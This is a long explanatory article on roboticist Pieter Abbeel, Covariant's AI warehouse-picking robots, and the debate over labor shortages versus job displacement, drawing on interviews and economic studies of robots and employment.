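# Pieter Abbeel on robots, automation and jobs

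## From the Berkeley lab to the first warehouse robots, 2017 to early 2020

Pieter Abbeel is a Belgian-born roboticist and a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he directs the Robot Learning Lab. Robot learning means training robots from examples, trial and error and data instead of programming each motion. Abbeel was also an early researcher at OpenAI, the AI laboratory that opened in 2015. According to NVIDIA's *AI Offers Versatile General Robots on Horizon, Says Robotics Visionary*, he spent nearly two years there and left in 2017 to start a company that makes AI for robots in warehouses and factories. His co-founders were his former students Peter Chen, Rocky Duan and Tianhao Zhang. They named the company Embodied Intelligence and later renamed it Covariant. Abbeel served as its president and chief scientist and moved to Amazon in 2024.

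Covariant's robots do "pick and place" work, which means finding one item in a bin or on a shelf, grasping it and putting it where it has to go. Warehouses have mostly left this job to people. A machine that does it well may cause displacement, in which workers lose tasks or jobs to machines. Companies that sell or buy such machines have often responded by pointing to a labor shortage, in which employers cannot fill jobs at the wages and conditions they offer. Abbeel has talked publicly about these robots since 2017, but in early interviews he spoke far more about what the machines could do than about the people already doing the work.

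Abbeel, a founder of Covariant, had a commercial interest in what he said. The company had raised $27 million by its public launch in January 2020, $7 million of it in 2017 and the rest in the first half of 2019, according to Controls, Drives & Automation's *Covariant launches to bring universal AI to robots* (2020). The venture firm Amplify Partners led the investors, who also included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Jeff Dean and Raquel Urtasun. Abbeel's stake does not make his technical claims wrong, but it is a good reason to distinguish them from the claims of his customers, his partners and the reporters who covered the company.

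### Teaching a robot to pick

A conventional industrial robot repeats a programmed motion. This works in a car plant, where the same part arrives in the same place every time, but it fails in a bin of mixed goods. Abbeel told the trade magazine Modern Materials Handling (*60 Seconds with Pieter Abbeel, professor at University of California Berkeley*, 2018) that the part the robot needs will lie in a different position on each attempt, surrounded by different clutter. Programming is also slow, and the robot can perform only the range of motions that someone has programmed.

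Embodied Intelligence started by training robots on human demonstrations. In Abbeel's account, a person wearing an ordinary virtual-reality headset and holding a controller demonstrates how to pick up an object. The system tracks the person's movement and passes it to a neural network, a program that finds patterns in data by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. From many demonstrations, the network learns to choose the robot's motion based on how the objects in front of it are arranged, including in arrangements that nobody has demonstrated.

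In March 2018, Abbeel said that a robot needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations to learn one action, depending on the surroundings, and that a person could easily perform 100 or more in an hour. At that pace, one person could teach it an action in roughly one to ten hours. The robot then usually succeeded 80 to 90% of the time.

The second method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns to reach a goal by trial and error. The Verge's *AI-powered robot pickers will be the next big work revolution in warehouses*, published on the day of Covariant's launch, gave the example of moving a given object to a given location. Attempts that reach the goal strengthen the behavior that led to them. Much of the practice took place in simulation, where a virtual robot could train for thousands of hours without occupying a real one. Covariant combined the two methods. According to *Packing Robots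 Get a Grip*, a newsletter item of February 2020, engineers first checked whether the robot could learn a new task from a few attempts, and used virtual-reality control when it needed more intensive training.

The company's warehouse robots shared a single neural network for every object and every arm, which Abbeel and the company called the Covariant Brain. Sharing a network makes economic sense because if one robot works out how to grasp an unfamiliar package, the others can use the result without the expense of learning it again.

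Abbeel himself pointed out a weakness of simulation in an interview, probably from 2019, on Voices in AI, a podcast hosted by the technology writer Byron Reese. A simulator is always simpler than the real world, he said, and researchers who think they have made great progress often find out otherwise when they try a real robot. He also contrasted the success rates in university research with those needed at Covariant. University research typically took a task from impossible to a success rate of perhaps 20 or 40%. Covariant's business was to bring such results into factories and warehouses, where a rate that low would be useless.

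Even the 80 to 90% success rate of 2018 leaves one or two failures in every ten picks, which somebody has to deal with. The most important measure in a warehouse is reliability, the share of attempts a robot completes without a mistake that a person must fix.

When Abbeel talked about saving labor in his 2018 interview with Modern Materials Handling, he mostly meant the labor of programmers. He said the technology would go beyond the "armies of PhDs" who programmed robots to do human tasks, and would let machines learn new tasks without them. He did not describe pickers and packers as a cost to cut. But the jobs he had in view were ones that machines could not yet do, and for which factories and warehouses in 2017 generally needed people. In MIT Technology Review's *These AI Hotshots Plan to Reboot Manufacturing by Jumping Inside Robots* (2017), he listed picking complex shapes out of bins,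 assembling electronics and handling wires, cables and fabrics, and described the company's targets as "completely out of scope" for existing automation.

### Legs and hands

Before focusing on warehouses, the founders spent nearly a year asking companies in different sectors where smarter robots would help. They found strong demand in manufacturing and logistics, especially for picking.

Abbeel explained the opportunity in warehouses by dividing the work into what people do with their legs and what they do with their hands, a division he repeated in a 2022 interview with ACM, the professional society for computing. The legwork is moving goods and people around the building, which conventional robots can take over. The hand work is finding the right item on a shelf or in a bin, grabbing it, scanning it and placing it in the correct outbound container or on a conveyor. Hardly anyone had automated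 the hand work. Abbeel's explanation was that, unlike transport, it needs robots that can see, learn and react to what they see.

Abbeel's explanation divides the work by technical difficulty, which clarifies the technology and also shows which jobs it could affect. In a warehouse that has already automated its transport, much of the work left for people is done by hand, so a robot that can pick would do a central part of their job. Abbeel did not estimate in that explanation how many people did each kind of work.

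### One robot near Berlin

At its launch, Covariant showed the press a robot in a warehouse outside Berlin owned by Obeta, a German electrical wholesaler. Knapp, an Austrian builder of automated warehouses, had installed it. The Verge described an arm that leaned over a conveyor and picked electronics components out of crates, guided by a six-lens camera array. It gripped with suction cups, which are easier to control than robotic fingers. Obeta had one of these robots, and Covariant had only a handful in full-time operation anywhere, across the apparel, pharmaceutical and electronics industries.

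Covariant claimed that the robot could pick and pack some 10,000 different items with an accuracy above 99%. Peter Puchwein, Knapp's vice president of innovation, said that robots without AI could pick around 10% of the products that Knapp's customers used, while the AI robot could pick 95 to 99%. Puchwein's percentages measure the share of a catalog that a robot can handle at all, while Covariant's measures how often the robot gets it right, so a robot could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

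If the 99% figure holds, a thousand picks would produce fewer than ten failures, compared with 100 to 200 at the 2018 success rate. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, and both companies behind the 2020 numbers stood to gain from sales. Puchwein said, however, that Knapp had tested the robot for three or four months and had searched the world for alternatives before choosing it.

The closest thing to an outside test came from ABB, a Swiss maker of industrial robots that was looking for an AI partner. In 2019 ABB gave 20 startups 26 picking, packing and sorting problems, and in February 2020 it formed a partnership with Covariant. Chen, Covariant's chief executive, described the contest to Eugene Demaitre of The Robot Report for *Covariant raises Series B funding for ‘AI robotics’ for unassisted autonomous manipulation* (Demaitre, 2020). Competitors knew half of the problems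 in advance, and the judges brought the rest when they visited. Other robots got stuck on an apple in the corner of a bin, or picked up two iPhones at once. According to Chen, only Covariant solved all 26 without help.

Abbeel told The Verge that robot picking, like self-driving cars, had plenty of flashy videos and too little testing in real conditions. "Our customers don't trust short demo videos anymore," he said, because they knew that most of the difficulty was in achieving consistency. Puchwein had the same complaint about startups whose robots failed as soon as Knapp tried them.

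How much labor a robot saves depends largely on its reliability. Chen told Demaitre that goods in e-commerce vary so much that a person might have to step in every ten minutes or so. Someone interrupted that often can look after only a few robots; with fewer interruptions, they might manage 10 to 20. Covariant said at its launch that its stations could run for more than an hour without human intervention. Abbeel rightly presented this as a milestone for autonomous robots, and it also meant that a warehouse would need fewer people for each machine.

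### Who said there were too few workers

In The Verge, the argument about a labor shortage came from the customer, Obeta. Michael Pultke, its head of logistics, said through a translator that it was very hard to find people for this sort of work. He said that Obeta relied on migrant workers to staff its warehouses and that the situation was the same across Europe. He concluded that "the future is more robots."

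The reporter then argued more broadly that there were not enough humans to do some jobs, and cited an industry report in which 54% of logistics companies faced staff shortages over the next five years. That figure is a forecast about companies, so it doesn't show how many jobs were vacant in January 2020. The article listed low wages, long hours, boring conditions and falling unemployment among the causes. Employers can change at least the wages and hours, and people later disputed whether a shortage really reflects low pay.

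Pultke gave a different reason in the launch announcement printed by Controls, Drives & Automation. He said that customers expected faster and cheaper delivery than ever, and that Obeta had to modernize its operations to stay competitive. He did not mention a labor shortage. A manager may well have both reasons, but they lead to different expectations about jobs. A company that buys robots because it cannot hire would presumably slow down if applicants turned up, while one that buys them for speed and cost would still have a reason to continue.

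Others around Abbeel made the labor shortage argument within a few months. ABB wrote in its partnership announcement that the industry struggled to find and keep employees for picking and packing. Chen told Demaitre in May 2020 that logistics operations were dealing with labor shortages and repetitive work. The same article quoted a remark by Abbeel about taking the technology to new uses, customers and industries.

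Some others watching the same market spoke more directly about robots replacing workers. Index Ventures led Covariant's next funding round. In *The Rebirth of Robotics*, its account of the investment, one of the firm's investors judged packing, stacking and picking to be monotonous and tiring, and expected that people would no longer be doing this work in five years. MIT Technology Review's *This is how the robot uprising finally begins*, a report on the rival startup Osaro, raised the possibility that such robots could replace people anywhere products need sorting or packing.

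Pultke told The Verge that the workers at Obeta did not see the robot as a threat, but as a chance to learn how to maintain the machines and so get a better type of job. In his view, machines should do the "stupid and simple" base work and people should look after the machines. No picker speaks in the article, and one robot was hardly enough to show whether workers would get those better jobs. Chen's estimate that one person could eventually look after 10 or 20 robots also gives reason for doubt, because there would be fewer new jobs than picking jobs taken over by the robots, unless the business grew a great deal. Some pickers might well move up, but it is hard to see how all of them could.

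### What Abbeel said about the dangers of AI

On Voices in AI, Reese gave Abbeel a chance to talk about jobs. Reese listed several futures that people imagine for AI: governments that listen to every conversation, an abundance in which few people need to work, the loss of every job from the simplest to doctor and lawyer, and killer robots. He then asked what worried Abbeel, leaving general intelligence aside, and what motivated him.

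Abbeel began with the benefits. He said self-driving cars could end car accidents, and robotics should make physical goods cheaper and quicker to arrive. He was more excited about how AI could help other sciences, and mentioned his own projects in circuit design and biology. In passing, he said people associate "AI replaces humans" with the traditional areas of AI, which are seeing, talking and moving.

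Abbeel then turned to the dangers of AI. He said he agreed with all the negatives Reese had raised, which taken literally would include the loss of every job, but he went on to discuss other dangers and not jobs. People might mistakenly give an AI the wrong goal, as in the well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips to a ruinous extreme. AI might also give some people far more power than anyone could have without it, such as the ability to listen in on every conversation and track people everywhere. Reese then asked about his work at Covariant and Berkeley. Abbeel said Covariant's robots could "help out" in factories and warehouses.

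One unscripted answer to a question with so many parts is weak evidence, but an earlier interview runs along similar lines. In *Everything is going to be touched by AI* (Hinssen, 2018), Abbeel endorsed the comparison of AI with electricity and said that it would make everything more productive and give certain companies an advantage over others. Neither he nor his interviewer, Peter Hinssen, brought up job loss. When Hinssen asked how dark the technology might be, Abbeel talked about how soon machines might reach full intelligence.

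Abbeel discussed the subject at least once in these years. He appeared on the ARCHITECHT Show (2017), a podcast, in the week his company launched. The episode notes list "the economic effects of automation" among the topics he discussed, but don't record what effects he expected.

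## What Abbeel said about labor and costs during the pandemic, 2020 to 2022

### Missing workers and growing warehouses

Abbeel came closest to a labor shortage argument in August 2022, when ACM asked him why warehouse logistics mattered to the global economy and how robots might change warehouses within 20 years. He said most people had probably given supply chains little thought until Covid-19 left stores short of goods. He said robots could make warehouses more efficient and more robust to "situations where human labor might not be available." He added that e-commerce had made the industry grow tremendously, and he thought having robots and people work together was the most effective way to support that growth and meet customers' rising expectations.

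Abbeel was making separate claims about resilience, growth and cooperation, and they have different consequences for employment.

Buying robots for resilience is a form of insurance. A warehouse that relies on people for every pick stops when they fall ill or have to stay at home, while one with robots can keep some orders moving. Abbeel did not say why labor might be unavailable, and his wording covers both an outbreak, which keeps people away at any wage, and a labor shortage, which may ease if employers pay more. A company that bought a robot arm for resilience would use it every day, so the arm could also reduce hiring in ordinary times, even when plenty of people wanted the work.

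Growth in orders can offset the labor that robots save. The number of people a warehouse needs depends on how many orders it handles and how much labor each order takes. If robots halve the labor per order, employment stays the same when orders double and falls by a quarter when orders rise by half. Abbeel gave no figures for either quantity, but in May 2020 one of his investors, Index Ventures, considered a future in which e-commerce rose from 12% of retail to more than 40 or 50%. At 48%, with total retail sales unchanged, warehouses would handle four times as many goods, and labor per order would have to fall by more than three quarters before they needed fewer workers. Some of that growth would come at the expense of shops, which also employ people.

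Working together with robots could mean one person looking after 20 robots or 20 people sharing one. Abbeel did not say which he had in mind, or how many people he expected in the warehouse of 2042.

Covariant referred to scarce labor more freely in its publicity. Business Reporter's *Covariant robots demonstrate new levels of picking and placing never witnessed before* (2022), a press release for a Covariant video, pitches autonomous robots as able to help warehouse managers "overcome labor shortages." The caption to a video of Peter Chen and Abbeel in Robotics 24/7's *Covariant Profile* refers to retailers facing "tight labor markets." Neither page attributes those phrases to Abbeel.

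### When a robot saves work

Abbeel made a more detailed economic argument about reliability in Weights & Biases' *Pieter Abbeel*, an interview that Lukas Biewald recorded in August 2021 for the podcast Gradient Dissent. The argument does not depend on a labor shortage.

Abbeel said most AI products can be useful even when they make many mistakes. A spam filter that removes 30% of the spam already helps. But a robot that succeeds 30% of the time probably makes a mess the other 70%, and cleaning up takes more effort than the robot saved.

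A failing robot usually does the wrong thing instead of recognizing a hard case and calling for help. In a warehouse, it may send the wrong item on, and someone at a later station has to notice and correct the error, which is often more work than picking the item properly. Abbeel also gave a household example: a robot folds almost all the laundry, then makes a mistake that leaves everything on the floor, which the robot cannot reach. He admitted that he was being a bit more cynical than the reality.

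He said such robots tend to become commercially viable at 99.5 to 99.9% reliability, where the supervision a person has to provide becomes "essentially negligible." Below that range, the supervisor may be as busy as before the robot arrived.

To see why a few tenths of a percentage point matter, suppose a robot attempts 600 picks an hour and a person needs one minute to fix each failure. These figures are invented and do not describe Covariant's machines.

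| Reliability | Failures per hour | Repair time per hour | Robots one person can cover | People needed for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 60 minutes | 1 | 100 |
| 99% | 6 | 6 minutes | 10 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 3 | 3 minutes | 20 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 36 seconds | 100 | 1 |

The table overstates how many robots one person can handle, because it assumes that robots never fail at the same time and that nobody has to walk between them. Even so, the figure in the 99% row is at the low end of the 10 to 20 robots per person that Chen, speaking for himself, suggested in 2020.

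Suppose also that a person picking by hand manages 600 items an hour. A hundred picking stations would then need 100 people without robots. With robots at 90% reliability, they would still need 100 people, all doing repairs. At 99.5% they would need five, and at 99.9% they would need one. Nearly all the labor saving therefore comes from reaching the bottom of Abbeel's range.

This arithmetic is the same whether workers are plentiful or scarce, but it affects different people. In a fully staffed warehouse, 95 pickers would need other work, while in a warehouse with 95 vacancies, nobody would lose a job but 95 openings would disappear. Growth might not save the picking jobs either, because with four times the orders, these robots would need 20 people, far fewer than the original 100. Other work in the building could expand.

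Abbeel also described obstacles that would slow automation. He told Biewald that a person can pick groceries and pharmaceuticals on the same day, but a robot needed a lot of new data for each new industry. Robots could reach 90% quickly, but 99.9% was much harder. Displacement would therefore probably spread industry by industry, as companies collected the data. The suction cups that Covariant mostly used also couldn't pick up some goods. Netting, for example, had to go to another station with a different way of gripping it.

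In SuperDataScience's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2021), Abbeel told the host, Jon Krohn, that one warehouse could easily hold a million different products and that new products or packaging would appear the following week. He cited an uncut, hour-long video of a robot working as evidence that Covariant's robots were reliable enough.

At an illustrative 600 picks an hour, a robot with 99.5% reliability would have about a 5% chance of getting through an hour without a failure, and one with 99.9% reliability would have about a 55% chance. But a company chooses which hour to publish, and one good hour doesn't show how the robot performs over months of changing stock.

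The reliability a machine needs also depends on what happens when it fails. Abbeel told Krohn that self-driving cars might go one, two or three hours without a person intervening, and that this was not enough to remove the driver. The driver has to stay in the car the whole time, whereas a picking robot can usually wait for help, so one person can look after several robots. According to Intel's written account of a 2020 podcast with Abbeel, Covariant deliberately chose tasks in which failure did little harm, which let its robots learn from their mistakes.

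### Why warehouses came before homes

In Intel's podcast *Smart Robots*, released in September 2020, Abbeel said the founders had met nearly 200 companies while looking for a market. They settled on warehousing and manufacturing because the work was too varied for conventional robots but the surroundings were far more controlled than a family home.

Abbeel also discussed cost with Biewald. A warehouse always has another item to pick, so a robot that does not tire can keep working, which spreads its purchase price over a huge number of picks. He thought picking up toys at home should be easier, since a toy tends to lie by itself on the floor rather than in a cluttered bin, but the owner might not find the robot worth the money unless it did this many times a day.

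Abbeel said a robot in a car factory could easily cost $100,000 and might lift a car every minute for ten years. His Berkeley lab had built a much less precise arm, called Blue, for perhaps $2,000 in parts, and he thought buying at scale might halve the cost. He suggested that a cheap arm that needed replacing every year might be fine for a home.

As another illustration, suppose a $100,000 warehouse arm makes 600 picks an hour, 20 hours a day, 300 days a year, for ten years. The hardware costs about 0.3 cents per pick. A $2,000 arm that picks up 20 toys a day and lasts a year costs about 27 cents per pick, nearly a hundred times as much, even though the machine is 50 times cheaper. Software, installation and repairs would change both figures, but only very large changes would reverse the order.

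In a 2021 talk that NVIDIA reported, Abbeel gave an explanation besides cost. He said that home robots were already possible mechanically and electronically, but that software was holding them back. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since better software would let a robot do more kinds of housework and so keep it busy for more of the day.

Abbeel told Biewald that after warehouses, robots might move into agriculture, some construction and the harder kinds of manufacturing, though he said "maybe" before each. These places are all partly structured, and robots can work in them without dealing directly with people, whom he called very unpredictable. The cooperation he praised to ACM a year later therefore probably meant that people and robots would divide up the tasks in a building and do little work side by side. He also told ACM that Covariant's approach could apply to farms and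 flexible manufacturing, because its method for developing the Covariant Brain was not specific to warehouses. If he was right, a displaced picker could not count on finding lasting manual work of a similar kind in those industries.

Abbeel's timing varied with the audience. On Intel's podcast he predicted that almost all robots would be learning robots in 20 years. In *These 5 robots could soon become part of our everyday lives*, Abbeel (2022) wrote that households and workplaces would come to depend on robots within five years, or by February 2027. None of the five robots in the article does housework, so this prediction is less bold than it sounds beside what he had told Biewald about homes. The robots deliver medical supplies, sort recycling, handle goods in warehouses and factories, run errands for nurses and pick crops, and a household could depend on most of them without owning one.

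### Who would gain the time and the money

In the same article, Abbeel wrote that he had grown up hoping for robots that would take on mundane daily tasks alongside people and make life more enjoyable. He called robots "allies and helpful teammates" and, later, "co-workers." Those words fit some jobs better than others. The hospital robot Moxi fetches supplies so that nurses, who keep their profession, can spend less time on errands, and Abbeel reported that nurses felt less stressed. A tomato-picking robot, however, does what might have been a farmworker's whole job. Abbeel mentioned that good picking could make a difference to the return on the crop, but he did not discuss the pickers.

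For warehouses and factories, Abbeel based his argument on safety. Citing Marc Segura of ABB, he wrote that robots were taking over jobs with high accident rates or lasting effects on health, and he called such tasks "not fit for humans." This is a serious reason to automate, and like the reliability argument, it applies even when there are plenty of applicants. It leaves open what the people who had those jobs would do next and what they would earn.

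Abbeel's most concrete example of saved time came from Gradescope, another company he had co-founded, whose software helps teachers grade exams. He told Biewald that chemistry professors at Berkeley could grade their frequent quizzes much faster with it, but did not want to spend less time on grading. They used the saved time to replace multiple-choice questions with deeper ones, so the tool improved their work rather than reducing it. But the professors could choose how to use the time, whereas in a warehouse the employer would normally decide.

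When Abbeel discussed money, he usually described gains for customers. He told Biewald that he did not think people could buy cars at current prices without robots on the assembly line, and he had earlier told Voices in AI that robotics should make goods cheaper. Lower prices help workers too, but someone who has just lost a warehouse job would need to save a great deal on purchases to make up for the lost wages.

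In the ACM and Gradient Dissent interviews, Abbeel did not discuss job losses, wages or retraining, and neither interviewer asked about them. Intel's account of its podcast does not mention them either. The episode notes for TWIML's *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial AI with Pieter Abbeel* (2021) list Covariant's goals and the changing needs of industry among the topics. They do not mention labor, but they are short and could easily omit a passing remark.

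Index Ventures did address the subject when it announced its investment in May 2020. It acknowledged that "replacing human jobs" was an especially sensitive topic when unemployment was high, and said it had a lot of empathy for the concern. It also said that distribution centers struggled to find and keep pickers, and that the work did not pay particularly well. It argued that robots could substitute for some human tasks but not for human beings, and that people had found better uses for their talents after past industrial transformations. The firm did not say how long that had taken, or who had supported the workers in the meantime.

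## How journalists and labor researchers answered, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, the month Biewald recorded the interview with Abbeel, MIT Technology Review examined what picking robots would mean for workers in *A new generation of AI-powered robots is taking over warehouses*. The article covers Covariant and its rival Osaro but does not mention Abbeel. The researchers it quotes were responding to the technology and the industry's case for it, while the economists who measured the effect on jobs studied robots in general. Neither the interviews nor the studies address what Abbeel said about jobs. Melonee Wise, who ran the warehouse-robot company Fetch, did comment on Covariant's approach in *AI Helps Warehouse Robots Pick Up New Tricks*, which quotes Abbeel, but made the technical point that a robot can become very reliable at one specific task without much AI.

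MIT Technology Review accepted that labor shortages had grown worse in the pandemic, and wrote that the shortages and a surge in online orders had together made AI-powered robots a necessity. Its evidence of demand came mostly from sellers. Covariant and Osaro reported growing interest from fashion, beauty, pharmaceutical and grocery companies, and Knapp said it had "a full pipeline of projects." This demand is consistent with a labor shortage, but a boom in e-commerce could also have produced it even if plenty of workers were available.

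Rian Whitton, an analyst at ABI Research, estimated that about 2,000 AI-powered robots were in use, typically one or two to a warehouse. He expected each warehouse to have ten or more before long, and the total to reach tens of thousands within a few years. Derik Pridmore, Osaro's chief executive, thought fully automated fashion warehouses could open within two years. Michael Chui, a partner at McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, pointed out that the world has millions of warehouses and nobody could refit them all overnight. With so few picking robots in use, their effect on employment was probably too small to measure, so the article discussed research on earlier kinds of robot instead.

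### What happened at Canadian firms that bought robots

That research came from Lynn Wu, a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. Wu told the magazine companies that adopted robots ahead of their industry became more competitive, grew and hired more people. "Any job loss comes from companies who did not adopt robots," she said. She also said that middle-skilled work would give way to low- and high-skilled work.

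Wu had done the study with Jay Dixon of Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, and Bryan Hong, a management professor. The journal *Management Science* published it as *The Robot Revolution* (2021), after the agency released a working-paper version, Dixon's *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (2020). Canada makes hardly any robots, so the researchers used customs records from 1996 to 2017 to identify which firms bought them. They linked those imports to tax data on 168,729 firms with at least ten employees. They also used a government survey of 3,981 workplaces that recorded the kinds of workers each employed.

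Firms that buy robots might have grown anyway, so the researchers matched adopters with similar firms in the same industry, province and year. As a second check, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes robot purchases more likely but should not otherwise affect hiring. Theirs combined the price of robots with the share of an industry's workers whose jobs in 1995 needed much manual dexterity and little verbal ability. With both methods, they found that a 1% larger robot stock went with about 0.015% more employees.

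Employment at adopting firms was flat for the five years before their first robot purchase, rose by about 10% in the year the robots arrived and then rose slightly more. Statistics Canada's *Study* (2020), a summary for the public, reported a gain of 15% relative to the industry's average. The flat years make it less likely that the gain merely continued an earlier trend, though a firm that has just won a big contract might buy robots and hire people at the same time.

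The workplace survey shows which jobs grew. The table expresses the survey's estimates as the change in employment associated with a doubling of the robot stock.

| Group | All workplaces | Matched workplaces |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled (high school or less) | +4.3% | +1.5% |
| Middle-skilled (trade, vocational or associate qualification) | −5.8% | −2.1% |
| High-skilled (university degree) | +1.1% | +1.3% |
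| Managers | −5.4% | −4.9% |

Departures of non-managers rose along with hiring, so a growing headcount did not mean that the same people kept their jobs.

These results are hard to apply to picking. Most picking jobs presumably require no more than high school, which would put them in the low-skilled group, the one that grew. But Dixon attributes that growth to manual tasks that robots could not yet do well, as in Amazon's warehouses, where mobile robots brought the goods and people picked and packed them. Covariant and Osaro set out to automate that remaining work. An article on the study in Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business publication, lists box packers among the workers whose numbers grow, while MIT Technology Review expected packing jobs to disappear. The study also leaves out wholesalers such as Obeta, and the robots it covers were especially common in car, machinery, plastics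 and metal plants.

### Growth at one firm and losses at another

The working paper's employment estimates cover firms that bought robots. They do not show how many jobs disappeared elsewhere or whether total employment rose.

Suppose a market has two firms with 100 workers each. One buys robots and grows to 110 workers, taking customers from the other, which shrinks to 80. All the job losses are at the firm without robots, as Wu said, but total employment has fallen by 10. The robots contributed to that fall even though the firm that bought them laid nobody off.

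The same example shows why comparing adopters with their rivals can mislead. The adopter grew by 10% while its rival shrank by 20%, a gap of 30 percentage points. If robots cause other firms to shrink, part of the measured gain is the rivals' loss. Statistics Canada's 15% figure is relative to an industry average, so it could include some of these losses.

Something close to this market existed in France. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturing firms from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots, but they were mostly large and accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment. Hours worked grew by 10.9% more at adopters than at comparable firms. When robot adoption among a firm's competitors rose by 10 percentage points, the firm's own employment fell by 2.5%. Across an industry, according to MIT News, a 20-percentage-point rise in robot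 use was associated with a 3.2% fall in employment. These are associations, and some adopters may have been stronger firms to begin with, but the results show that Wu's finding can hold in an industry that is losing jobs.

The best-known estimate for the United States is by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They compared 722 commuting zones, areas in which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. In their model, robots displace workers from tasks, which lowers employment, but they also make production cheaper, which raises demand for labor in other tasks and industries.

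Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each zone's exposure to robots rather than simply comparing places that had many robots with places that had few, because local troubles might have driven both robot purchases and job losses. A zone scored high if, before robots spread, many of its people worked in industries that later adopted them quickly. To exclude causes specific to the United States, they took each industry's pace of adoption from European countries that were ahead in robotics. The most exposed zones had shown no unusual trend in employment or wages before 1990.

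One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population with jobs by 0.39 percentage points, and wages by 0.77%, relative to other zones. That is about six fewer jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and services that lost customers when local incomes fell. Extending the period to 2014 reduced the estimate of jobs lost per robot to about four.

The national loss was smaller, at 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and the profits. This figure depends on further assumptions about trade between zones and about the robots, such as that each one does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with the national figure than with the local estimate.

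The estimates of 3.3 and six jobs lost per robot are not a reliable basis for predicting job losses from Covariant's robots. The car industry had 38% of the industrial robots in use, and the machines of 1990 to 2007 could not have picked mixed goods from a bin. Still, material handlers lost jobs too, along with welders and assemblers.

Newer research has mostly strengthened the link between the two results. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025) studied US manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022 and found 15% more employment at plants that adopted robots than at matched plants that did not. They also found that non-adopters lost employment because of the adopters, so the 15% figure has the comparison problem described above.

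In *Robots and Workers* (2025), Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen used Dutch records that follow individual employees from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots increased total hours worked by 4.3%, while hours fell at their competitors. Within the adopting firms, hourly wages fell by about 5.4% for workers whose tasks robots could do, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, and rose by about 3.4% for everyone else. Part of that gap came from differences in whom the firms employed. When the economists followed the same people over time, the changes shrank to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain. Workers in replaceable jobs were also less likely to stay employed.

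The Dutch result matters more to a picker than the firm's growth, and it is compatible with Abbeel's argument that automation would support a growing industry.

### Too few workers, or too little pay

A warehouse that cannot fill its picking jobs could attract more workers by paying more, shortening shifts or making the work less tiring. Higher wages are therefore an alternative to robots, at least for a single employer. The Economist's *New robots—smarter and faster—are taking over warehouses* listed both rising labor costs and difficulty in finding workers as reasons for the boom in warehouse robots, and the two can be hard to separate.

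An invented example shows why. A warehouse needs 100 pickers and can find 80 at $18 an hour. It could find all 100 at $21, but it would presumably have to give the raise to the 80 it already has. Its wage bill would rise from $1,440 an hour to $2,100, so the 20 extra pickers would cost $33 an hour each. A robot that did one picker's work for $25 an hour would be cheaper, even though people were willing to work for $21, because the company would avoid giving the other 80 a raise. The manager could truthfully say that the company cannot find enough pickers at the pay it offers.

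The objection is weaker for a whole economy. A warehouse that raises its pay may take workers from another one nearby, which only moves the vacancy. Chui made a broader case for automation in MIT Technology Review's 2021 article. Aging was already shrinking the workforce in a number of countries. Chui said that half of economic growth over the past 50 years had come from more people working, and that this source was going away, so there was "a real imperative to increase productivity." Higher wages can make up for retirements only by persuading some retirees to come back.

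Acemoglu's research supports the link between aging and robot adoption. He and Restrepo attribute the faster spread of robots in the European countries they used largely to faster demographic change. According to the Dutch study, adoption is especially strong in economies with labor shortages and aging workforces. So the economists who measured job losses also accept that scarce labor leads firms to buy robots. Scarcity does not protect the workers whom robots displace, though it should make it easier for them to find other work.

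Population aging is also slow. It is a good reason to expect fewer workers over decades, but it does little to explain why one warehouse could not hire in the summer of 2021. Higher productivity also does not automatically raise warehouse pickers' pay. Chui added that "we also just need to make sure that the workers can share the benefits."

In a later interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Wu suggested a way robots could make hiring harder. People used to accept low pay in an entry-level job because it could lead to a better one, she said, but that trade-off no longer makes sense now that there are fewer middle-skilled and supervisory jobs to move up to. She saw this as the reason for union drives at Amazon warehouses and Starbucks. If she is right, an employer that automates its mid-level jobs would have to offer more for entry-level work to attract the same people. Wu also expected new middle-skilled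 jobs, including robot technicians, but she thought workers would have five or ten years to retrain, compared with the 30 or 40 that earlier industrial changes had allowed.

### Looking after the robots

Obeta's Pultke had promised in 2020 that pickers could move up to maintaining the machines. By 2023, Radial, an e-commerce fulfillment company, had installed 12 picking robots running on the Covariant Brain at a warehouse in Louisville, Kentucky. In Retail Brew's *AI-powered automation is helping retailers keep up with demand*, the site's director, Chris Epley, said that some pickers had become "bot tenders" and that employees' jobs had become more technical. He recalled that people had some reservations at first but quickly got used to the robots. Covariant's Chen said reskilling usually went smoothly.

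Matt Beane, an assistant professor of technology management at the University of California, Santa Barbara, disagreed about the quality of the new jobs. He had spent years doing fieldwork inside warehouses, and told Retail Brew that moving up to bot tender made a job less engaging. The article does not include the number of warehouses or workers behind this finding, or how he measured engagement. But Beane had watched the work in person and was not selling robots, while Epley and Chen were speaking for the companies that had bought and built the machines. A job can also be both more technical and duller. Someone who tends picking robots may spend the shift clearing small failures and never do the part of the work that the robots do well.

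Supply Chain Digest's *Research Says Impact of DC Robots on Job Numbers will be Modest* (2020) had reported a similar forecast, that robots would not greatly change the number of warehouse jobs over the following decade but would make the work less skilled and subject workers to "relentless" scrutiny. In the Canadian survey, employees got less notice of their working hours after their employers invested in robots.

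The Retail Brew article also included a happier example. Andreas Doppelmayr, who sells beard-care products in Oslo, had installed a different company's robots. He said most of the former warehouse staff now worked in the office, and one had moved into sourcing products. Beane thought such a move was probably not the norm. It is easier in a small, growing business than in a large warehouse with hundreds of pickers and few office jobs.

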